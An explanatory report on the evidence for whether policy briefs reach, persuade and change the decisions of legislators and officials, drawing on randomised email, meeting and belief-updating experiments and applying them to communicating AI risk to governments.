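# Whether policy briefs change decisions, and what the evidence means for communicating AI risk to governments

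## What a policy brief is and what counts as changing a decision

A policy brief is a short, non-technical document that sums up the evidence on one policy question for the people who have to decide it. Universities, think tanks, charities, government agencies and international organisations write them, mostly for policymakers who will never read the underlying studies. "Policymakers" here means anyone who makes or prepares public decisions, including legislators and their staff, ministers, mayors and civil servants. People who want governments to act on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) write briefs too, and like everyone else who writes them, they face the question of whether a brief changes what a government does.

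Finding out whether policy briefs change decisions requires careful definitions. A quotation doesn't show that a brief had an effect, since a minister can quote one that changed nothing. Asking officials what influenced them can also miss effects, since an official can act on a brief she no longer remembers reading.

### The brief and its neighbours

Policy briefs have no standard format. In *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making*, Derstroff, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 guides to writing them and found recommended lengths from one page to about 28, with two to eight pages the most common. For their trial of a brief in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) adopted a definition that fits most of what people send: a concise, standalone document that addresses a specific policy issue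 and avoids jargon.

A full report includes the methods, data and qualifications. A policy brief leaves most of that out and explains what the findings mean for one decision. Some authors publish both, for example in the 1:3:25 format that Derstroff and colleagues describe, with one page for the message, three for a summary and 25 for the full report.

A briefing is a meeting in which someone explains an issue to a policymaker, answers questions and often leaves behind a document called a policy brief. When a policymaker receives both, we cannot attribute any effect to the brief alone.

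Lobbyists' position papers can look just like policy briefs. *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) includes an MP's description of a "crib sheet" on a bill, which the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, had sent round within about 48 hours. It covered what the bill was trying to do, where it missed opportunities, what it ought to do and what the unions' own policy was. A position paper like this starts from what an organisation wants, whereas a brief is supposed to start from the evidence. The two can be hard to separate, because most of the guides in the 2026 review tell authors to include recommendations, and Beynon and colleagues note that guides disagree over whether a brief should stay neutral. A reasonable test is whether the authors would have published the evidence if it had pointed the other way, though outsiders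 can rarely apply it.

In a British ministry, civil servants give the minister formal advice in a document called a submission. According to *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a think tank, a submission usually explains why the minister has to decide, sets out several options with their risks and benefits, and makes a recommendation, with the evidence in an annex. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* describes how most submissions also go through several rounds of internal approval before they reach the minister's office. An outside brief has no such standing, and nobody has to answer it. If it has any influence in a ministry, that is probably because the official who drafted the submission took a figure or an option from it.

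### Who reads and who decides

Kenny and colleagues report that British MPs generally leave finding research to their staff, partly because they lack time. An MP typically employs three or four people, who draft questions and amendments, prepare material for debates and handle constituents' problems. Parliament itself employs clerks, librarians and researchers, who must serve all members impartially. Some of them also write briefs. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology produces POSTnotes, which w4mp's *POST Training for Academic Researchers* describes as four-page summaries that draw on the research literature and interviews and are reviewed by outside experts. Only members vote, and since Parliament mostly scrutinises the government's policies rather than making its own, a brief to an MP tends to aim at an amendment, a question or a committee's report.

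American legislators have more room to start laws themselves, but they rely on staff just as heavily. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who went to work in the Senate, describes the staff hierarchy in *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2025). A chief of staff runs the office, a legislative director oversees all policy, and legislative assistants each cover a set of issues, often far from anything they studied. Committee staff have deeper expertise. In her account, senior staffers filter what reaches the member, so a brief addressed to a senator is in practice a brief for the senator's staff.

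In a ministry, officials may have worked on a submission for weeks or months before anyone political sees it. The private office, a small team of civil servants around the minister, then sifts the submissions, and special advisers, who are the minister's political appointees, add comments. One former adviser could receive between 30 and 50 submissions in a day, according to the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*. The minister then decides, but if the matter affects other departments, the minister also needs colleagues' agreement, either in cabinet, in a committee of ministers or by letter, which Whitehall calls a write-round.

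### Three ways to use research

Suppose a research group publishes a brief proposing that AI companies report serious accidents to a regulator within three days. An official drafting a bill copies the deadline into it. This is instrumental use, where research directly shapes a particular decision. A legislator who is not working on a bill reads the same brief and starts to think of AI as something like aviation, an industry that learns from its crashes. This is conceptual use, because her understanding of the problem has changed but no one could trace the change to a decision. A minister who has favoured such a rule for years cites the brief against his opponents. This is tactical use, where someone cites research to defend or attack a position that someone already holds.

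The distinctions go back to Carol Weiss, who studied how American officials used social science in the 1970s. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) set out seven meanings of research use, and later scholars have mostly worked with these three. Some add a fourth. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) includes imposed use, where officials consult research because their organisation requires it. Weiss thought people overrated instrumental use. In a 1977 article, she argued that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem.

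Research uptake is the umbrella term for any use of research by policymakers, whether or not it changes what they decide.

### Influence as a counterfactual

A brief influenced a decision if the decision, its content or its timing would have been different without the brief and with everything else the same.

Nobody can observe what decision-makers would have done without the brief. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviews how researchers assess the effect of health research on policy and describes two main approaches. An evaluator can start from a piece of research and trace forward to what it influenced, which keeps the focus on that research but tends to neglect other influences on the decision. Or the evaluator can start from the decision and trace back, which gives a more realistic picture of the many influences but often cannot isolate the effect of any single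 study. Both approaches rely heavily on documents and on what people recall.

The definition also works poorly when briefs are substitutes for each other. If two groups send a minister the same proposal in the same week, and either brief would have been enough to change the decision, removing one changes nothing. The definition therefore counts neither brief as influential, although the pair is. When many groups are lobbying on a topic, it can make more sense to ask about the whole campaign than about one document.

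Four awkward cases show what the definition commits one to.

If a minister cites a brief after she has already decided, her decision would have been the same without it, so the brief did not influence it, however prominent the citation. *Organisational capacity and its relationship to research use*, a study of Australian health agencies, distinguishes types of research use by timing: instrumental and conceptual use come before a decision, and tactical use comes after it. Timing is a good clue, but government decisions often involve several people. If the minister needed the cabinet's agreement, and a doubtful colleague agreed because of the brief, the government's decision depended on the brief even though hers did not. The test of whether a decision would have been the same without the brief therefore gives a clear answer only once someone has specified which decision is meant and who made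 it.

If a staffer reads a brief and then edits a draft law so that the duty to report accidents covers companies that run AI systems as well as those that build them, that counts as a changed decision because the draft's content is different. How much the change matters is a separate question, though small clauses can matter a great deal. The claim that the brief changed the decision could still be wrong if a government lawyer would have made the same correction a month later anyway, or if a committee strikes the clause out, in which case the brief influenced a draft but not a law.

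A brief can influence a decision by stopping a proposal, even though nothing visibly changes. Weiss, in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), counted keeping things as they are among the decisions an organisation can make, and a stopped proposal counts as influence under the counterfactual test. This influence is harder to prove, as Beynon and colleagues concede about any deliberate choice of the status quo. A minister who rejects an option in a submission leaves a written record, but an official who quietly omits the option because of something she read does not. Tallies of new laws and amendments miss stopped proposals, and outsiders have little means of checking a group's claim to have stopped one.

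The last case is a brief that shifts opinion years before a law passes. It can pass the test in principle, but in practice its influence is hard to trace. Weiss used the term "creep" for the process in which officials absorb research, draw on it long afterwards and cannot say where the idea came from. She added that many policies build up from small steps in many offices without any moment of decision, so the comparison has to be with what the government would otherwise have ended up doing. Each passing year also makes it more likely that somebody else would have supplied the idea, so it is usually more believable that a brief made a law come sooner than that the law would never have come without it.

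### From arrival to government action

After a brief is sent, several separate things can happen: it arrives, someone reads it, the reader's belief changes, a policymaker takes a different public position, and the government does something different. Beynon and colleagues drew up a similar sequence for their trial but warned that real readers do not follow it neatly.

A brief can fail to change a decision at several steps, for different reasons. Busy people discard documents because of a title or an unfamiliar source. Those who read the brief have a prior belief, meaning what they thought before they saw the evidence and how firmly, and a firm one may not change. A legislator persuaded by the evidence may still vote with her party. Even if she cosponsors a colleague's bill, meaning she formally and publicly supports it, the bill may die in committee.

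In an invented example, a thousand offices receive a brief, 300 open the email, 100 read the brief, 20 readers change their minds and five take a new position. An evaluator who reports that 30 per cent of offices opened the email has measured engagement, which is a recorded sign of attention such as an opened email, a click or attendance at a session. The figure is accurate, but the evaluator can learn almost nothing from it about the five who took a new position. Whether the government acts depends on who those five are.

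Readers can also skip steps. A staffer may forward a brief unread to the one colleague who needs it, or misunderstand it and act on it anyway. So a brief that fails at one step may still have an effect at a later step, but anyone who claims that effect has to measure it there.

### What the experiments measure

Experiments estimate what policymakers would have done without a brief by randomly choosing which of them receive it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, workload and sympathy for the subject, so the group without the brief (the control group) shows roughly what the other group would have done without it. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the brief is the likely cause.

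A field experiment studies policymakers doing their real work. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, for example, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices to either a programme that put them in touch with researchers or a lighter service that pointed them to public resources. They then examined the bills the offices introduced.

A survey experiment randomly varies what respondents read in a questionnaire. Half see a paragraph of evidence and half do not, or the groups see versions that differ in a single detail, and then everyone answers the same questions. This gets closer to beliefs, which public records rarely show, and it can isolate the effect of one feature of a text. But the respondents are given the text, so the experiment doesn't test whether a brief would reach them. Their answers also have no official consequence, so an official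 can tick "would support" without committing to anything.

Field experiments have a complication of their own, which is that researchers can send a brief but cannot make anyone read it. What they measure first is the effect of the offer: the average effect on everyone they invited or sent the brief to, including those who ignored it. Imagine that they send it to 500 offices and hold it back from another 500. One office in five reads it, and reading raises the chance of supporting a bill by 10 percentage points. Nothing changes in the 400 offices that ignored it. Over all 500, then:

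effect of the offer = share who took it up × effect on those who took it up = 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points

Dividing the 2-point difference by 0.2, the share of offices that read the brief, gives an effect of 10 points among readers. This is safer than dropping the 400 offices that didn't read it and comparing the 100 that did with the control group, because offices that read a brief on AI are likely to be offices that already cared about AI. The control group contains about 100 such offices too, but nobody can tell which they are. Dividing by 0.2 still assumes that no control office got hold of the brief and that the brief had no effect in offices that left it unread. A staffer who forwards the brief without reading it would violate the second assumption. The 10-point estimate also applies only to the kind of office that reads briefs.

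Dilution also makes effects harder to detect. An effect one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many offices to detect, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, and the US Congress has only 535 voting members. A field experiment that finds no effect may have tested an unpersuasive brief, or a persuasive one that few people opened. But the 2-point effect is still the right figure for a group deciding whether to send briefs, because the group can't make anyone read them either.

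## Whether briefs reach policymakers and get read

A brief's effect depends first on how many recipients open it. For much of what official bodies publish, that number is small.

### Reports that few people download

In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, Doemeland and Trevino (2014) counted downloads of 1,611 policy reports that the World Bank published between its 2008 and 2012 fiscal years. Nearly a third of the reports (517) had never been downloaded. Almost 40 per cent had between 1 and 100 downloads, and only 25 reports had more than 1,000. The newer reports had been available for less time, but that can't fully explain the low numbers, because 88 of the 303 reports from 2008 still had no downloads by the end of the period. Of the 1,201 reports that the researchers could look up in Google Scholar, 1,054 had no citations.

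Some press coverage took this to mean that nobody used most of the Bank's reports. In *Of report downloads and impact*, the World Bank objected that these were technical reports on particular countries and sectors, delivered to the clients who commissioned them, often by email or on paper. The objection was reasonable, because a report on keeping girls in middle school may need only a few readers in one education ministry, and all of them could have read it without using the public website. Informing public debate was a stated aim of only 49 per cent of the reports.

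Downloads can also overstate readership, since people save files they never open. The researchers could not see where a download came from, so one by a finance minister's adviser counted the same as one by a student.

The Bank also cited a survey in which, in more than three-quarters of the answers, respondents credited a report with changing policies, regulations or institutions. That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Doemeland and Trevino note that the Bank got an answer to this question for only 113 of the 210 projects the survey covered, and that the staff member in charge of each project could choose whom to ask.

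Many United Nations reports are also "not widely read", Secretary-General António Guterres told member states in August 2025 (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) at an informal meeting of the General Assembly*). He said the UN Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports in the previous year, 20 per cent more than in 1990. The top 5 per cent had more than 5,500 downloads each, while one in five had fewer than 1,000, and he added that downloading a report doesn't necessarily mean reading it. The UN was short of cash at the time, and Guterres wanted fewer meetings and reports, according to the Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025).

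Part of the UN's problem is that resolutions require it to write reports whether or not anyone wants to read them. More than half of all UN mandates, the instructions that member states give the organisation, require a report, and three in five reports cover recurring topics.

A raw download count means little without information about the intended audience. A UN report with 900 downloads is in the bottom fifth of UN reports, but the same number would have put a World Bank report close to the top 2 per cent there.

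### What happens to emailed briefs

Email lets researchers see more clearly whether briefs arrive and get read, because they can follow each recipient separately. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, tried to email nearly every state legislator in the United States in the spring of 2021. They sent two rounds of emails, two weeks apart, and delivered 12,662 emails to 6,509 legislators. The emails were about abuse, neglect and other bad experiences in childhood, and how these affect mental health later in life. Each email summarised the evidence, linked to a one-page policy brief and offered a conversation with the lead researcher.

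There were three versions. One gave national figures on how common such experiences are, another gave figures for the legislator's own state, and the third gave the state figures plus an estimate of what child maltreatment costs the state's public services. The researchers assigned each state a single version so that colleagues in one legislature would not pass different versions around. They measured opening with an invisible one-pixel image in each email, which registered a view when it loaded, and a unique link to the brief for each legislator.

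Of the 6,509 legislators, 1,220 opened the first email, 208 clicked through to the brief and 16 asked to talk to the researcher. The second email did slightly worse on opens and clicks and drew 22 requests. The results for the first email, by version, were:

| Version of the email | Opened it | Clicked on the brief | Asked for a conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National figures | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
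| State figures | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Democrats opened the version with costs more often than the version with national figures (28.4 per cent against 19.3 per cent). Republicans opened the two at nearly the same rate (17.4 and 17.8 per cent). Local figures without costs made no difference among Democrats and seem to have put Republicans off, since only 11.3 per cent of them opened that version.

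Purtle and colleagues attribute the extra opens to the words "economic impact" in the subject line, because people see that first. The extra opens didn't lead to more reading, as clicks on the brief were about the same whichever version an office received. In the two months after the first email, legislators who got the version with costs were also no more likely overall to mention the topic in their posts and newsletters.

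Even the effect on opens is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers randomised 50 states, and legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, so the trial provided far less information than 6,509 independent people would. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect hardly changed but was no longer statistically significant. With so few states, the trial could reliably detect only an effect that multiplied the odds of opening by more than six. The finding about Democrats is therefore a reasonable guess to test in the next trial, but it is too uncertain to justify writing every brief around costs.

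Legislators' answers to earlier surveys were a poor guide to what they opened. Republicans had rated economic evidence on these issues more highly than Democrats did. In a 2012 survey of 862 state legislators, reported in *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials*, 55 per cent gave high priority to research that was brief and concise. The brief in this trial was a single page, but about 97 per cent of offices never clicked on it. Purtle and colleagues recommend putting the most important findings in the email itself, because most people who open it will go no further.

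The true share of offices that opened the emails could be higher than 18.7 per cent, because some email systems block the hidden image that records a view. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a legislator or an aide had opened an email. Neither problem should bias the comparison between versions, since random assignment spreads such errors evenly.

One email is also a harsh test, because an office that misses it may open the next one. A team at Penn State's Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects researchers with legislators, sent five emails about research to roughly 3,000 state legislators in the summer of 2020. All of them worked on health and family issues. The team then sorted them by how they had handled the emails, as Pugel (2021), in *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?*, describes:

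- 46 per cent never opened any of them.
- 19 per cent opened every one, quickly.
- 19 per cent opened a few, quickly.
- 16 per cent opened a couple, slowly.

Just over half of the legislators opened at least one of the five emails, much more than the 18.7 per cent who opened Purtle and colleagues' first email. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repeated emails, because Pugel's team had picked legislators who already worked on the subject and wrote to them during a pandemic. A sixth email would probably not have reached many of the 46 per cent who opened none.

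Party, age and having a graduate degree did not help predict which group a legislator fell into. Women, white legislators and junior legislators engaged more. Pugel suggests that senior legislators engaged less because they have more staff to handle their email and more responsibilities, such as chairing committees. She advises communicators to start with the people likely to respond. That will raise the open rate but steer briefs away from committee chairs, who have more say over which bills move. A group that wants to change a decision may do better by reaching one chair's aide than ten junior members who open every brief.

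Better emails can raise these rates somewhat. In four quick randomised trials, the Penn State team sent fact sheets on COVID-19, police violence and domestic violence to state legislators and to state and federal staff. *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (Penn State, 2022) reports that the tactics that most often raised engagement were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by the committees they sat on. How common the problem was in the legislator's state made little difference, which fits Purtle and colleagues' result for local figures. The gains from subject lines are also modest. In another series of trials from 2020, cited by Purtle and colleagues, changing how the subject line framed an issue never changed opens by more than 21 per cent in relative terms, which is at most four more offices in 100 if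 19 would have opened the email anyway.

These trials all measure only engagement. Members of the same group later ran the SCOPE trial, which tested whether such emails change how legislators use research in public (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*).

### An experiment with emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran the same kind of test on AI policy. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed nearly every state legislative office, more than 7,300 in all, to learn whether stories attract legislators' attention as well as expert information does. AI seemed a hard case for stories because legislators might be expected to want facts on such a technical subject.

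Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails combined three types of content with two ways of framing the issue. The narrative emails told a story, the expert emails gave neutral factual information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. One frame was about economic and geopolitical competition, and its story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The other frame was about ethics and social effects, and its story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. All the emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December.

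The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and narratives raised it by 34 per cent. The difference is too small to favour stories, so stories did as well as facts. The frame made no difference either, and Schiff and Schiff add in their account for the London School of Economics that this held regardless of party.

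Those percentages are relative to the control group, and the number of additional offices that engaged was probably small. Suppose that 3 per cent of control offices engaged, about the share that clicked on Purtle and colleagues' brief. An increase of 28 to 34 per cent would bring the rate to about 4 per cent. If the think tank sent each kind of content to a third of the offices, or some 2,400, that would mean 20 to 25 additional offices nationwide. Even if the control rate were several times higher than the assumed 3 per cent, most offices would still not have engaged.

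The control email also makes the gain harder to interpret, because it linked to an organisation's website while the others linked to a specific story or fact sheet. Some of the additional clicks may have come only because legislators' aides would rather open a story about a wrongful arrest than a think tank's home page.

Offices in professional legislatures, which sit for longer and employ more staff, engaged more than those in other legislatures, some of which meet for only about a month a year. Offices in states that had not yet passed any law on AI also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information are therefore also the hardest to reach by email. The finding about states without AI laws may be more out of date than the other, because the emails went out a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was still an obscure subject for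 most state legislators.

Clicks are weak evidence of influence even when an experiment measures them well. The person who clicked could have been an intern, or an opponent looking for something to attack. Attending a webinar is better evidence, because it takes about an hour of someone's working day, but an attendee can still leave with the same opinion.

The lack of a click doesn't prove that the brief failed either, because an aide may take the one useful figure from the email and never follow the link.

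### Who gets a meeting

A briefing avoids some of these problems, since a policymaker who has agreed to a meeting will at least hear the argument, but getting the meeting is difficult. Published records of ministers' meetings, such as those of British ministers with AI companies, show who got a meeting but not why. Records of campaign donors in the United States have the same limitation. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, so donors could get more meetings even if their money made no difference.

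Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. The group asked 191 House representatives, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor of the bill, to each meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby. All of these CREDO members had donated to political campaigns, and the experiment varied only whether the representative's office knew that.

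The researchers first sorted the offices into sets of three that were similar in ideology, environmental voting record, years in Congress and other traits. They picked one office in each set at random, and its scheduler received an email requesting a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two schedulers received the same email, except that it described the visitors as "local constituents". The group asked for half an hour with the member or, failing that, a staffer, and sent only one reminder if nobody answered. It did not claim in the emails that the visitors had given money to that particular member.

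| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, down to legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get some kind of meeting, and the difference, shown in the last row, could easily be chance. But they were more than three times as likely to see a senior official and about five times as likely to see the member or the chief of staff. The exact ratios are uncertain because the counts are small. Donors saw the member or chief of staff in eight offices out of 64, against three out of 127 for the comparison group. Still, Kalla and Broockman calculate that a difference this large would come up by chance less than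 one time in a hundred. For members of Congress alone, the probability is about seven in a hundred, so that result is less secure.

It is less clear why the label worked. Offices may have hoped for a donation, or wanted to keep the money away from an opponent. The researchers also acknowledge that offices may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Whatever the reason, a group with no donors among its members can't use the same method.

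The experiment gives almost no information about whether access changes decisions. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of them had never answered the meeting request.

The bottom row of the table may be the most useful for people who write briefs. Two emails were enough to get ordinary constituents a meeting with someone in 43 per cent of offices, most often a legislative assistant or the director of the local office. By contrast, only 3 per cent of state legislators clicked on a brief from a university researcher. The comparison isn't fair, because CREDO approached members as part of their own political base and could offer a dozen local voters. An outside research group might do much worse. Still, a brief that a constituent hands to a legislative assistant reaches someone whose job is to know the issue, and hardly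 any of the emailed briefs did.

### Summaries by AI

All of these email trials took place before AI chatbots were in general use. An official who receives a long document can now have an AI model summarise it, and institutions have begun to apply AI to the many documents they produce themselves. In the same speech, Guterres said that AI-assisted analysis could now flag possible duplication before member states adopt another mandate, in a body with more than 40,000 resolutions and decisions. Searching official texts for overlaps is a different task from summarising a brief that arrives from outside, but both appeal because they save people from having to read everything.

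If officials routinely use AI to summarise incoming documents, the brief loses part of its advantage over the full report. Much of its value has been that somebody has already shortened the report, and a model can cut 80 pages to one in a few seconds. A model can't as easily supply the author's judgement about which decision the evidence bears on, or give officials a reason to look at the document in the first place.

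Authors would also lose some control over what the official sees. A summary of the brief may keep the recommendation and drop the uncertainty around it, or the reverse. As a precaution, authors can state the main finding, its size and its main qualification together in one plain sentence near the top, rather than leaving any of them to a chart or footnote. They can also have a few common models summarise a draft and check what is missing.

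Engagement would also become harder to measure. Software that processes an email could load the hidden image or follow the link even if nobody reads the email, while an official who reads only the summary may not be counted. An open rate of 19 per cent could then be too high or too low, and the sender couldn't tell which.

Software summaries don't help if nobody looks at the email, unless the official also lets the software sort the inbox. The software would then determine which briefs the official sees, much as schedulers and junior aides do now. The same tools also make briefs take less work to write, so each one will probably compete with more briefs for attention.

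## Whether reading a brief changes beliefs

A policymaker can read a whole brief without changing her beliefs. The brief may have been unpersuasive, or she may have responded correctly to weak evidence. To tell which, we need to know roughly how much the evidence should have changed her beliefs.

### How far a belief should move

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which tells a reader how to combine what she already believed with what a new study found. If her uncertainty and the study's random error both follow a bell curve, the rule comes down to a weighted average:

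new belief = (1 − w) × prior belief + w × study's finding

The weight on the study, w, depends on how unsure the reader was and how noisy the study is:

w = (prior standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior standard deviation)² + (standard error)²]

The prior standard deviation measures how unsure she was before she saw the study. The standard error measures how far off the study's estimate is likely to be by chance, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

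Suppose a reader expects a tutoring programme to raise exam pass rates by 20 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10, so she would give about two-to-one odds that the true effect lies between 10 and 30. She then reads that a study found an effect of 5 points. If the study's standard error is 10, the weight she gives it, w, is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, and her new belief is halfway between 20 and 5, at 12.5. If the standard error is 5, w is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, and her new belief is 8.

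Other readers who also expected 20 points should end up somewhere else if they were more or less sure of it:

| How sure the reader was of 20 points | New belief if the standard error is 10 | New belief if the standard error is 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very sure (standard deviation 2) | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| Fairly unsure (standard deviation 10) | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Almost no idea (standard deviation 50) | 5.6 | 5.1 |

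A reader may hardly change her belief because she has already read ten studies, not because she is stubborn. She may also be overconfident, but the formula can't be used to check this because it takes her prior belief as given.

Policymakers also have to ask whether a result from elsewhere applies to them. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) handles this by adding the variation between places to the study's own error. If our reader thinks effects differ from place to place with a standard deviation of 10, the more precise study should move her estimate only to about 13, instead of 8.

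### A randomised trial of a policy brief

Of the trials covered here, only the one Beynon and colleagues published in 2012 tested an ordinary policy brief on its own. They emailed more than 75,000 people on the contact lists of two development research organisations and offered them a chance to win £100 for each follow-up questionnaire they completed. About 1% (807 people) completed the first questionnaire.

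The three-page brief summarised a review of whether farming programmes improve the nutrition of children in developing countries. These programmes included home gardens and biofortification (breeding crops to contain more vitamins and minerals). The review found that people grew and ate more of the foods the programmes promoted. It found little or no effect on children's nutritional status, but most of the studies were too small to have detected one.

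The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 200. One group received the basic brief. Another received the brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, a co-author of the review. A third received the same opinion piece, but credited to an unnamed research fellow. The control group received a placebo, a brief of similar length and format about the Millennium Development Goals.

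Before and after reading, the volunteers rated how effective each programme was and how strong the evidence for it was, or answered "don't know". The brief clearly reduced "don't know" answers. Compared with the placebo, it raised the share of people with an opinion about the strength of the evidence by 27 percentage points for biofortification, 20 for small fisheries and 17 for home gardens. It made no difference for breastfeeding, cash transfers or deworming, which the questionnaire asked about but the brief did not cover, so people probably did not form opinions just because the survey kept asking for them.

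The average ratings of the evidence, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), show what happened to people who already had a view:

| | Biofortification | Home gardens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No opinion before: rating after reading | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Opinion before: rating before and after | 2.7, then 2.4 | 2.9, then 2.6 |
| Rating the researchers thought the review supported | 1 | 2 |

People who had no opinion beforehand and then formed one ended up closer to the review's conclusions than people who already had an opinion. Those who already had an opinion changed their ratings of effectiveness even less, by about 0.1 on a three-point scale.

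These are before-and-after averages, and the comparison with the placebo group is less clear. In one of the report's regressions, the brief had no significant effect on average ratings. In another, which separates the three versions of the brief, all three lowered ratings of the evidence on biofortification. According to a World Bank blog post about the later journal article, the limited effect on beliefs came from readers who started without an opinion. The trial is therefore good evidence that a brief can help people form an opinion, but only weak evidence that it can change the opinion of someone who already has one.

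Beynon and colleagues suggest that a brief with a clearer message might have had a larger effect. For beliefs about effectiveness, this is consistent with the formula, because a review of small, weak studies has a large standard error and shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much. But the brief showed fairly conclusively that the evidence was weak, so readers who had rated it strong had good reason to lower their rating by more than 0.3 points.

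Some readers seem to have missed the message. The researchers interviewed five people who had kept an inflated view of the programmes throughout. Two of them worked on other subjects and remembered little of the brief. Two remembered it better but hadn't noticed that it was more cautious than they were. The fifth had noticed, but argued that the brief showed a lack of data on biofortification and didn't disprove what he knew from experience, which is a reasonable reading of an inconclusive review.

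People with strong views did not dismiss the brief either. Those who had rated the evidence for home gardens "very strong" found the brief more convincing than other readers did. They may have read their own view into it, or some of them may give high ratings to everything. The trial didn't measure how sure people were of their opinions, so it can't distinguish firm believers from people who had ticked a box without much thought.

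### Sharing without believing

The three versions of the brief had about the same effect on beliefs but different effects on what readers planned to do next. The opinion piece made people more likely to say they would tell someone about the brief's message, and with Haddad's name on it, they were also more likely to say they would send the brief on. Only about one in five of the volunteers had said they knew of him.

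A week later, 60 per cent of those who had planned to tell someone reported that they had. But they may have passed on something the brief didn't say. When the researchers asked for its key message, some readers answered that biofortification was a proven solution, which is close to the opposite. So a group that counts how often people forward its brief could be including people who misunderstood it and passed on their mistake.

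The trial also gives a reason to doubt readers who say a brief changed their work. A week after reading, some volunteers said they had changed a policy or practice on the topic of their brief, but those who had read the placebo said so at almost the same rate.

These results come from an unusual group of readers. Four in five had a master's degree or a doctorate, and three-quarters dealt with farming or nutrition in their work. Few were policymakers in any strong sense. Most worked for aid organisations or charities, and half rated their own influence on government decisions in this area at 2 or less out of 10. People who volunteer for a study of research may be unusually open to evidence, which would make the brief look more effective than it is, or they may have unusually settled views on nutrition, which would make it look less effective.

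The response rate also fell quickly. Of the 807 volunteers, 412 answered the questionnaire straight after reading, 262 answered a week later and 233 after three months. The groups lost people at about the same rate, so the first comparison is probably fair. Too few people answered all four questionnaires to show whether the new opinions lasted.

### What Brazilian officials did with a finding

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran their experiment on decision-makers. They recruited 764 municipal officials, almost half of them mayors, during breaks at conferences in Brazil in 2017 and 2018. The experiment concerned early childhood programmes, which Brazilian municipalities can set up themselves.

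Each official worked alone on a tablet. First she estimated how much such a programme would raise children's cognitive skills in her own municipality. The tablet then offered her the result of one real study, chosen at random from four, and told her only where the study took place and how many people were in it:

| | Smaller study | Larger study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing country | Jamaica, 130 | Colombia, 1,420 |
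| Rich country | Michigan, 123 | United States, 4,667 |

To see the result, she had to bid tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. She had 100 tickets and named the most she would give up. The tablet then drew a price at random, and if it was no higher than her bid, she paid that price and saw the result. Her best bid was what the result was worth to her, since bidding more could make her overpay and bidding less could make her miss a result she would have paid for. The price was usually zero, so the researchers could observe how almost everyone reacted to the evidence, not only those keenest to see it.

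Officials offered 45 tickets on average, which Hjort and colleagues value at roughly 36 US dollars, and 99 per cent offered something. They bid about 9 per cent more for the larger studies. The tickets were their own, so the bids show personal curiosity but not whether a mayor would spend public money on research.

When officials saw a study's result, they gave it about one-third of the weight and their earlier belief two-thirds. An official who expected an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and learned that a study found 0.1 would typically move to about 0.3. For comparison, the researchers told participants that an extra year of high school in Brazil is worth about 0.2. Officials changed their beliefs less after a second study than after the first, as they should have, since they already knew more.

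They also gave more weight to larger studies, though by much less than the formula implies. The Colombian study had 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the ratio of weight on the study to weight on the prior should then have been 11 times as high for Colombia, but it was only 1.8 times as high. Whether a study came from a rich or a developing country made no difference, although Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred research from places like their own.

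The average also hides a lot of variation between officials:

- 28 per cent didn't change their estimate at all.
- 43 per cent moved part of the way towards the study.
- 13 per cent moved past it.
- 15 per cent moved away from it.

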